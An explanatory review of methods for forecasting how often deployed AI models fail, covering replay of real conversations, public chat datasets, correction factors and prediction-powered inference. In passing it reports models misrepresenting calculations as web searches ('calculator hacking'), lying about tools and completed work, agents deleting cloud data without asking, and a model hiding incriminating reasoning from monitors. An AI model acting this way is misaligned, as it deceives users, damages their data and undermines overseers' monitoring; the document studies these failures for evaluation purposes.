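A replay forecast can be wrong for two reasons. People may send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old model, or the replay software may not behave like the live product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues went back after the release and replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. If r stands for a failure rate and r(5.4) for the rate in production, then

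$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first fraction on the right compares old and new prefixes with the same model and software, so it measures the error from the prefixes. The second compares replay and production with the same model and source of conversations, so it measures the error from the software and everything else around the model.

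These errors can cancel out. If the old prefixes raise the estimated failure rate by a factor of 1.5 and the software lowers it by the same factor, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. A small overall error is therefore weaker evidence for the method than a small error from each source.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay software. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with a different pipeline from the one used in production, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its software before a release but can't obtain conversations that users haven't had yet.

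However, they publish this breakdown only for GPT-5.4, and the prefixes may have mattered more in an earlier release. When GPT-5.2 was the new model, its replay rate for disallowed sexual content was 37.8 per 100,000. In the next comparison, where it was the old model, the rate was 100.3. The first figure presumably comes from GPT-5.1's conversations and the second from GPT-5.2's own. If so, either people made different requests once GPT-5.2 was out, or OpenAI changed its software in between. GPT-5.2's production rate was 88.7, close to the second replay rate but far above the first, which would have served as the forecast.

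Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error from the prefixes. A single model's failure rates vary considerably from week to week, which complicates any correction.

### How did replay miss calculator hacking?

Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's production rate was 11.0 per 100,000. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, which would have suggested that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem, but the actual rate was 35.2. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2.

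Chance can't explain an error of this size. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases. Three cases give a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000 for the underlying rate, far below 35.2.

The choice of conversations can't explain the 21-fold error either. If old prefixes never caused an error of more than about 2.5×, the software must account for the remaining factor of at least eight. Even if OpenAI had known exactly what users would write to GPT-5.4, its forecast would therefore have been no higher than about 4 per 100,000.

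The failure involves a tool, so differences in the software would plausibly affect it. In a replay, the model may have a slightly different browser tool, or different instructions about when to use it, and this may remove most of the opportunity for the trick. The study doesn't identify which difference was responsible. Replaying real prompts doesn't help much with forecasting a failure that depends on something the replay doesn't reproduce.

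The best evidence that replay can reveal new kinds of failure also comes from calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the release. This was probably an easy case, both because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had, according to OpenAI's announcement, the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and because the researchers already knew what they hoped to find.

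The search found no new failures in GPT-5.4's production traffic, as predicted. The discussion of rare failures covers how rare a new failure would have to be for such a search to miss it.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and contacts other services. A single task may involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at the time. Giving the new model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, because an unreleased model might delete or leak real data.

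This is why OpenAI had another language model simulate the tool results, giving it the original conversation, the old code, past tool results and read-only network access. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any failures. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The simulator can also run commands on a copy of the code in an isolated container and return the real output.

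These four sources raised the share of replayed versions that passed for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw a real final turn by GPT-5.4 and a replayed one by GPT-5.5. Each source the team tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more. The test was reasonably demanding because agents had alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds.

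However, a result close to 50% is convincing only if the judge is good. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for the GPT-5.6 system card, the replayed version won only 42% of the time. The card doesn't say whether the judge had improved or the simulations had gotten worse.

The simulation may also be less realistic where the new model's new failures are likely to be. The original conversation is a good guide as long as the new model does roughly what the old one did, but when the new model takes a different path, the simulator has to invent more of the results. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

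Replayed conversations can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rates. OpenAI checked the rates by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. Since the model and the conversations were the same in both, this tested the replay software but not whether replay can forecast failure rates.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed tasks from its own staff and found that Sol took "severity 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of OpenAI's observations about Sol exceeding its instructions came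 from replay.

This suggests that replay can give a correct warning about agents. But some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol itself, so OpenAI had some experience of how people used it. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the result is a poor guide to how often Sol does such things for outside users.

### OpenAI grades its own forecasts

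OpenAI built the models, chose the conversations, ran the replay, wrote the graders and judged the results. The study includes unfavourable findings, which suggests that the team reported its results honestly, but outsiders can't check them because nobody outside OpenAI has the conversations. An independent replication would need either access to OpenAI's traffic or another developer willing to repeat the study on its own traffic. The closest substitute is to replay public conversations, which the next section covers.

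Using the same grader to measure both the forecast and the production rate can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is, if the grader makes the same mistakes in both places. Suppose a failure really occurs 5 times per 100,000 responses in the replay and 10 times in production, so the forecast is off by a factor of 2. If the grader also wrongly flags 20 harmless responses per 100,000 in each, the measured rates will be 25 and 30, and the forecast will seem to be off by a factor of only 1.2.

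Graders can also affect the comparison between two models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported a possible rise in fabricated facts. But it suspected that its software for removing personal details was causing false positives, and that these might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others. Replay did worst relative to the no-change forecast in this category, and the grader may be part of the reason.

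### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts before some releases. In the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases, which it saw when it compared GPT-5.4's replay rates with the model's production rates. The forecasts also count failures in the model's output before OpenAI's other safeguards act, so users should see fewer failures than forecast.

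OpenAI states its forecasts more cautiously in the GPT-5.6 card. It compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel out, and emphasises the change instead of the absolute rate. It forecast that disallowed content overall would be about as common as before. The only significant changes in individual categories were a 40% rise in sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses) and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful responses on mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. At that level, up to one category in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed, so either result could be a false alarm.

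OpenAI also published a check of its software, in which it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, where most errors were small enough to be noise, and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be noise. The replay of Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because replay had missed nearly all of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. To interpret the zero, we would need to know how well the new software reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

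The GPT-5.6 card doesn't include a check of the forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible after the measurement software changed between the two cards, and it says it will prioritize such checks in future. Improving the software is the best way to reduce the largest errors, but each improvement makes old forecasts harder to check. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and measurement software and running them once more after the release, alongside the new ones, to test the forecasts.

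The graders may become less reliable too. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's reasoning, and some failures are hard to recognise without it. Someone who sees only a false statement can't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of internal Codex tasks. But it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it pushed the model to evade its monitors, and other tests also indicate that Astra is better behaved. Even so, some of the drop in flags could come from failures the grader no longer detects. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal this, because the same grader would miss the same failures in production.

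## Can old public conversations stand in for recent private ones?

Developers keep their users' conversations private, so a university or government institute that wants to make its own forecasts by replay has to use conversations that people have agreed to publish. These are usually older, and the people who wrote them may not resemble a product's users. OpenAI has tested how much this matters by replaying public conversations with its models and comparing the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

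### Who wrote the conversations in WildChat?

OpenAI used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. To collect them, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where programmers host demonstrations of AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing that the researchers could publish the conversation. People at 204,736 internet addresses used them between April 2023 and May 2024.

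About 59% of the conversations consist of one message and one reply, and only 3.7% go beyond ten exchanges. In the sample that OpenAI replayed, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

The contributors weren't typical users either. Zhao and colleagues think most were connected with the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from an account. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but only 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both collections contain real conversations, so choosing one over the other can nearly double the share of flagged messages in a test.

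*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In late summer 2024, at the end of the periods studied, users asked the model to write something in 55.3% of WildChat conversations and 11.6% of Copilot conversations. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% of WildChat and 49.2% of Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Later parts of WildChat also contain many near-identical prompts that look automated.

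Some of this gap may come from Copilot's connection to a search engine, which encourages people to ask factual questions. Hicke and Tomlinson compared what people asked for, not how often models failed. Finding out whether the gap matters for a forecast would require measuring failure rates on both sets of conversations.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two members of the same team, reports a version that adds o3 and GPT-5. The extra models changed the averages, so figures from the paper and the post shouldn't be combined.

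| | Williams and colleagues (paper) | Sheahan and Carroll (post) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Error with WildChat | 2.44× on average | within about 11× for 95% of forecasts |
| Compared with OpenAI's own conversations | 1.75× on average | WildChat errors 1.86 times as large |
| Comparing models on one kind of failure | picks the better of two 63.9% of the time | average rank correlation of 0.57 |
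| Error on misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Error on misaligned behaviour, reasoning hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |

The post gives the 95% range as 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. The two comparisons with OpenAI's own data also use different baselines. The paper's 1.75× comes from replaying recent production conversations, which a developer could do before a release. The post compares WildChat with replays of each model's own conversations, which don't exist until after the model's release.

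The forecasts are clearly informative, since the failures in the post vary in frequency by four orders of magnitude and the WildChat rates roughly follow the real ones. Testing on WildChat prompts also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate that Sheahan and Carroll describe as similar to the real one. Old prompts can therefore expose a new failure, since nothing in the old conversations could have suggested this trick to the model.

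### What can an evaluator claim with errors this large?

Suppose a replay of WildChat produces one kind of failure in 20 of every 100,000 responses. If the true rate is within a factor of 11 of that, it lies between about 2 and 220 per 100,000. Of the 20 kinds of failure that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4, 17 had production rates in that range. The forecast is therefore little help in judging whether this failure is more or less common than the others.

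Replaying old public conversations can support some rough claims. If the replay finds a failure in 1% of responses, the evaluator can say with reasonable confidence that the failure occurs in at least 1 in 1,100 responses in real use. That may be enough to contradict a developer who calls the failure extremely rare, but not to check a claim that its rate has been halved.

Comparing two models should be easier, since errors common to both cancel out. Still, comparisons based on WildChat picked the wrong model 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Williams and colleagues found that this improvement over guessing is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0025), but it leaves any single comparison unreliable.

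The post's rank correlation gives a similar result. It is 1 if WildChat and production put the five models in the same order for a given failure, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Sheahan and Carroll found an average of about 0.6, which is the value you get by swapping the first and third models in an otherwise perfect ranking of five. At that level, WildChat is too unreliable for identifying the safest model on any one failure.

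Sampling noise explains part of the error for rare failures. At GPT-5.4's production rate for extremism, 100,000 replies would contain about five cases on average, but a given sample could easily contain two or eight. An evaluator could reduce this noise by replaying all one million conversations, but that wouldn't reduce errors that arise because the people in the public conversations differ from production users.

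An outsider would probably do worse with WildChat than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran its replays with the same safety software it used for the production measurements, and it already had tested graders. An outsider using the API may not have ChatGPT's instructions, tools or filters, and software differences caused the largest errors even in OpenAI's own replays.

A developer could help outsiders by publishing its production rates. On the rates that Williams and colleagues published, the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a geometric average factor of 1.8. The 2.44× for WildChat covers three models, so the comparison is rough, but an outsider who knew the old rates might have done better by assuming no change than by replaying 100,000 conversations. Replaying WildChat does sometimes reveal a new kind of failure, which a no-change forecast can't do.

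### Failures that involve tools

The chatbots in WildChat mostly held conversations rather than acting as agents, so Sheahan and Carroll looked separately at six kinds of failure they considered most relevant to agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, and concealing uncertainty. They report that the multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large for these six as for the others.

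The typical forecast was off by much less than a factor of 37. Five models and 19 kinds of failure make 95 forecasts, and 95% of these were within a factor of 11, so only about five can have been worse. The average error across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, was also only 3.6×. A few very large misses probably explain the difference. If one of the 30 forecasts for the six failures were off by a factor of 1,000, it would add about 33 to the plain average but barely change a geometric average.

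Tool use may not be the only cause, since a model can also fabricate facts or conceal uncertainty in an ordinary chat. Of the other 13 failures, 11 concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, so the split also roughly separates dishonesty from harmful content. Dishonesty may be harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to tool use.

The result is still a reason to be cautious about testing agents this way. The production rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with many tools are much less common than in Codex. If WildChat is an imperfect guide to tool use in ChatGPT, it is probably a worse one for a coding agent, but nobody has measured how much worse.

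### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect misaligned behaviour. To see how much this matters, OpenAI graded the WildChat replies again with the reasoning hidden. The average error rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in the paper and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the post. The paper's difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115), but with so few kinds of failure, the test could easily miss a real effect.

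Hiding the reasoning increases the error more when the failure depends on what information the model had. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

The two graders may also have flagged different responses, even though the average error rose only slightly. A grader that can't see the reasoning could miss ten lies and mistake ten honest errors for lies, leaving the rate unchanged. That's fine for forecasting a rate, but an evaluator who wants to show examples of lying could end up presenting honest errors.

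### Why does WildChat agree with Petri?

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of failures to look for.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with scores from Petri, whose synthetic scenarios test for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. They took the scores from a chart in Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) and had to infer some of the model names from release dates. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two tests put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

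This close agreement is surprising because one test uses everyday chats and the other uses elaborate traps. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what models do when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality and reveal little about rare, serious misbehaviour.

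The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. Sheahan and Carroll also found that both sets of scores improved similarly over time. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help separate these explanations.

Both sides of this comparison are tests, so the 0.973 doesn't show that either ranking holds in real use. The only comparison with actual use in production covers OpenAI's own models, and there tests on WildChat conversations identified the better model 63.9% of the time. That task was harder, because the models are closely related and were compared on one kind of failure at a time.

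The grader may also favour models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this and repeated the grading with o3, which reversed only five of 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the preference. A grader from another company would be a better check.

### Are there newer conversations to replay?

Some researchers study public conversations without replaying them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for signs that the model failed the user. The results show how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved, not how a newer model would. The study excludes conversations that WildChat labels as adversarial or explicit, which suits its purpose, but an evaluator who replayed the same selection would miss many of the requests most likely to produce harmful content.

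Newer chat collections include the later version of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, and *sharetrawl* (2026), which contains 244,484 conversations from nine platforms and is updated weekly. But people chose to share the conversations in *sharetrawl* by public link, and they probably shared impressive, funny or alarming ones more often than dull ones. Its failure rates could therefore differ more from those in normal use than the rates in an older but less selective collection.

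Much more public data is now available for agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, including about 2 million tool calls. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of this collection with another source to study 20,574 sessions.

The programmers in SWE-chat had to install a logging tool and publish the results, so abandoned sessions may be missing. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and all deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

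*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by collecting sessions that GitHub, a site for sharing code, displays publicly whether or not they succeed. The collection contains 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, with prompts, reasoning and 28 million tool calls. An outsider could use it to build something like OpenAI's tool simulator, since it includes the original conversations and past tool results, and much of the code is public.

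But the replay would be incomplete, because the session records often lack the instruction files and comment threads that the agent was given. Nearly all the sessions also come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, working on public code. A company's private code may lead to different requests and different failures.

No one appears to have checked any of these newer collections against private failure rates, and OpenAI appears to be the only laboratory that has published such a check for WildChat. This matters because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it may predict failure rates better for those models than for others. They ask other developers to repeat the test, which wouldn't require releasing private conversations. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers have already published aggregate figures on 13.5 million private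 Copilot conversations. A developer could publish aggregate failure rates too, along with its grading instructions, and outsiders could then measure the error in their own forecasts.

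## Can a correction factor turn a test score into a deployment rate?

A developer that has released several models knows how often each one failed in testing and in use. It could work out how the two rates relate and use a correction factor, which is a number or fitted function, to convert the next model's test score into a forecast of its failure rate in use. In the worked example with hostile and ordinary prompts, a fixed factor of 300 gave a forecast that was only a third of the true rate, but a developer could try to learn a more flexible relationship from several past models.

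### A line through three points

Williams and colleagues did this to give replay a competitor. They turned GPT-5.4's failure rates on the Challenging Prompts into forecasts for production, with a formula they fitted separately for each of nine kinds of failure:

$$\log(\text{production rate}) = \alpha\,\log(\text{Challenging Prompts rate}) + \beta$$

They estimated α and β from three earlier models. If the slope α is 1, the production rate is always the same multiple of the test rate. If it is 0, the test score says nothing about production. These are the figures for hateful content:

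| Model | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 production responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the test prompts. On these rounded figures, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.16 and gives a forecast of about 19 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues, who had the exact counts, got 18.6. The production rate was 39.0, or 2.1 times their forecast.

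With a slope of 0.16, doubling the test rate raises the forecast by only 12%. The forecast is therefore little more than an average of the three earlier production rates, whose geometric mean is 19.8. The data also hardly determine the slope. It is 3.9 for a line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, 0.4 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and slightly negative for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

The standard prediction interval for a new point on a fitted line shows how little three models can tell us:

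$$\hat y \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{(x_{\text{new}} - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

Here x and y are the logarithms of the test and production rates, and s measures how far the points scatter around the line. The multiplier t depends on the confidence level and on how many points are left over after the two needed to draw a line. Three models leave one (one degree of freedom), and t is then 12.7 for a 95% interval, compared with about 2 for a large sample. For hateful content, s is 0.82 and the square root is 1.17, so the interval extends 12.2 in each direction on the log scale. That is a factor of roughly 200,000 each way. The lower end is about one failure in a billion responses, and the upper end is nearly four million failures per 100,000 responses, which is impossible. Even a 68% interval spans a factor of about 6 each way, from 3 to 109 per 100,000. (All of this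 is arithmetic on the rounded figures.)

The results were no better for the other categories. The slopes in this table also come from rounded figures. The remaining columns are rates per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | Slope | Forecast from the fit | No-change forecast | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
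| Help with violent crime | −0.60 | 23.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 0.16 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | none | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The median error of the fit is 1.9×, while the no-change forecast, which ignores the test, has a median error of 1.4× and is closer in five of the nine categories. (These forecasts include the correction that Williams and colleagues made after seeing the results.)

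The fit for sexual content has a negative slope because earlier models that did worse on the test did better in production. So when GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the test, the formula predicted that the production rate would fall, but it rose.

For non-violent wrongdoing, the formula predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. GPT-5.4 had no failures on these test prompts. Because zero has no logarithm, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count before calculating a rate. This makes the forecast depend on how many prompts the test contains. The 0.7 forecast implies that there were roughly 300. If the test had included ten times as many prompts and GPT-5.4 had still passed them all, the forecast would have dropped to about 0.1, even further below the actual rate. On extremism, none of the three earlier models had any failures in the test, so any slope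 can only reflect differences in how many prompts the developer graded.

A developer could make better use of the same data by assuming that all categories share one slope but have their own β. For the eight categories other than extremism, the shared slope is about 0.23. The largest error falls from 16× to 2.1×, and the 95% interval for hateful content shrinks to a factor of about 3 each way, or 7 to 52 per 100,000. This calculation benefits from hindsight, and it treats the categories as independent, although a change to a model or its software may move several of them together. Its median error of 1.5× is also still higher than the 1.3× from assuming no change in these categories.

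### How many past releases would be enough?

Fitting a line also requires assuming that the relationship is linear and the scatter is roughly normal. Tan and Zrnic propose a method that needs neither assumption in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026). The analyst collects past tasks that have both a synthetic and a real result, calculates the gap between the two results for each task, and uses the spread of those gaps to correct a new synthetic result that has no real counterpart.

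The method relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the tasks, including the new one, would not change their joint probability distribution. In other words, nothing marks out the new task as special. If so, its gap is equally likely to take any rank among all the gaps. With T past tasks, the chance that the new gap lies between the smallest and the largest past gap is

$$\frac{T-1}{T+1}$$

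With three past releases, this is only 50%. A guaranteed 95% interval requires at least 39.

To apply the method to the hateful content figures, treat the ratio of production rate to test rate as the gap. For each percentage point of failures on the test, GPT-5 had 0.97 failures per 100,000 production responses, GPT-5.1 had 2.4 and GPT-5.2 had 8.5. Multiplying the smallest and largest of these ratios by GPT-5.4's test failure rate of 5.7% gives a 50% interval of about 6 to 48 per 100,000, ignoring the sampling noise in each rate. GPT-5.4's actual production rate of 39.0 lies inside it. The fitted line gives almost the same 50% interval, 7 to 50, so the absurd width of its 95% interval comes from having too few releases, only three, for that level of confidence.

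Tan and Zrnic had far more past tasks in their main example, 33 from an earlier wave of a real survey. They asked a GPT model to answer as members of various American political groups rating other groups from 0 to 100, and compared its average ratings with the survey's. Their intervals for the new wave covered the true averages at the intended rate of 85%. Intervals that treated the model's answers as real responses were too narrow and missed the true averages.

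A developer with few releases might use past tasks from other kinds of failure, other products or older models. Tan and Zrnic give less similar tasks less weight, and they prove that the interval's coverage falls by no more than a penalty based on how different the tasks are. But the penalty depends on probability distributions that a developer sees only once, so in practice the developer has to judge how large it is. For example, the old gaps would clearly no longer apply to a model trained to do well on the test itself.

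### Reweighting by kind of input

The methods so far treat a test score as one number. A developer who can sort inputs into kinds, and knows how common each kind is in use, can correct for the different mix directly:

$$\hat R_P = \sum_k w_k\,\hat f_k$$

Here w is the share of deployment inputs that belong to kind k, and f is the model's measured failure rate on test inputs of that kind. The developer doesn't need data from past releases to do this calculation. In the worked example, one deployment prompt in a thousand was hostile. If the developer knows that the new model fails on 5% of hostile prompts and 0.04% of ordinary ones, reweighting gives the model's correct failure rate in deployment, 0.045%.

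The formula requires that the model fails equally often on each kind of input in the test and in use, and that the test includes every kind users send. It also needs accurate shares. If the test inputs are independent and the shares are known, the uncertainty is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_P) = \sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k}$$

where n is the number of test inputs of kind k. The squared weights mean that the precision depends mostly on the inputs that are common in use, however many rare ones the test contains.

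Reweighting can remove the bias of a stress test, but it can't make up for a shortage of ordinary prompts. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 prompts, 900 of them hostile. The new model fails on about 45 of the hostile prompts and almost certainly on none of the 100 ordinary ones. Reweighting then gives a failure rate of 0.005%, a ninth of the true rate. Seeing no failures in 100 ordinary prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% on such prompts, so the result should be given as a range from 0.005% to 3%. The developer would need to run 10,000 ordinary prompts to expect even four failures on them, and the estimate would still have a standard error of about half its value.

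Choosing the categories is also difficult. The inputs in a broad category may differ between the test and real use. With the Warsaw chatbot, for example, the gap between generated and real questions remained within most topics. Narrower categories make the inputs more alike but leave fewer in each, which increases the variance.

Reweighting is more useful when the tester designs the test around it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replay tests could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for this in the calculation. The tester would then know exactly how much more likely each conversation was to enter the sample, instead of having to guess afterwards.

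### Adding a small real sample

If a developer can get some real results for the new model, for example from a limited release, it can measure the error of a cheap method instead of inferring it from older models. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let C be the cheap verdict on a case (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and Y the true one. The developer has cheap verdicts on N cases, plus both verdicts on n further cases, and calculates

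$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - C_i)$$

The first term is the cheap estimate. The second is the average amount by which the cheap verdicts are wrong. Because the two sets of cases are separate, their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-C}^2}{n}$$

Suppose the cheap method finds failures in 2.0% of 10,000 cases. On another 500 cases, judged by both the cheap method and the true one, the true failure rate is 0.4 percentage points higher. The two verdicts disagree on about seven of these cases, so their differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. Adding the 0.4 points gives a corrected rate of 2.4%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.1 points. The 500 true verdicts alone would give a margin of 1.3 points.

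The gain is modest because the error correction still uses only 500 cases. Running the cheap method on a million cases instead of 10,000 would leave the margin at about 1.1 points. To reduce the margin further, the developer needs either more true verdicts or a cheap method that agrees with them more often.

This method needs no assumption about how good the cheap method is. A bad one makes the interval wider without making it wrong, at least in samples large enough for the usual approximations. It can even make things worse than using the real data alone, as *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out for automatic graders. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the cheap verdicts by a weight λ, estimated from the data. A λ of 0 ignores them, and the best choice of λ is never worse than real data alone in large samples. If ρ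 is the correlation between cheap and true verdicts, the n true verdicts are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}$$

true verdicts without the method. With unlimited cheap verdicts, the number of true ones needed falls by a share of ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and finds that it becomes less accurate with fewer than 20 true verdicts.

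*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) applies the method to a model grader, using 568 conversations with AI agents in which experts had marked whether the agent's behaviour was a security risk. The experts flagged 52.5% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 65.5%. Martinon and colleagues then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the true rate, repeating this 1,000 times with different labels. The correction removed the 13-point error and made the 100 expert labels as informative as 143 to 157 labels without the grader, depending on the version of the method. The formula gives 140 for the correlation of 0.59.

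However, the method assumes that the predicted and true verdicts come from cases of the same population, and Martinon and colleagues say that their software doesn't handle differences between the two. A developer who puts synthetic prompts in the first sum and real conversations in the second violates this assumption. By itself, prediction-powered inference corrects errors in the verdicts but not in the choice of inputs.

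### How many real trials can simulation save?

Simulated trials can still replace the cheap verdicts if the tester can pair them with real trials. The tester draws a large set of tasks from those the system will face, simulates them all, and has people do a small random sample of them.

No published study of language models appears to have done this and reported how many trials with people it saved. The closest work is *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025), which used language models to generate extra text samples for regression analyses on subjects such as politeness and political stance. Combining these samples with real data raised the effective sample size by more than 50% in the best case, while analyses of the synthetic data alone were badly biased. However, the analyses were about texts written by people, not about how an AI system fails.

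In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real customer service conversations without applying this correction. They tested four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries at Nubank, a digital bank, and graded 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations per version on five kinds of failure. For the worst version, the average failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. The simulation put five of the six possible pairs of versions in the right order. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built for comparison, ranked the version that was best in production as the worst.

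Nubank uses the simulated scores to decide which versions to test live with customers, without trying to convert the scores into production rates. Alcobaça and colleagues argue that this use doesn't require the scores to match those rates exactly. In one live trial, a model chosen with the help of simulation raised by 8.8 points the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person. This supports using simulation to find good candidates, but a live trial of the chosen model can't show whether the simulation wrongly rejected a better one.

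Researchers could also correct the simulator instead of its results. *CUEing User Simulators* compares several ways to make simulated users act like specific people on τ²-Bench, where the agent succeeded with real users 61% of the time. When Llama simulated the users, the version without any of these methods came closest to that rate.

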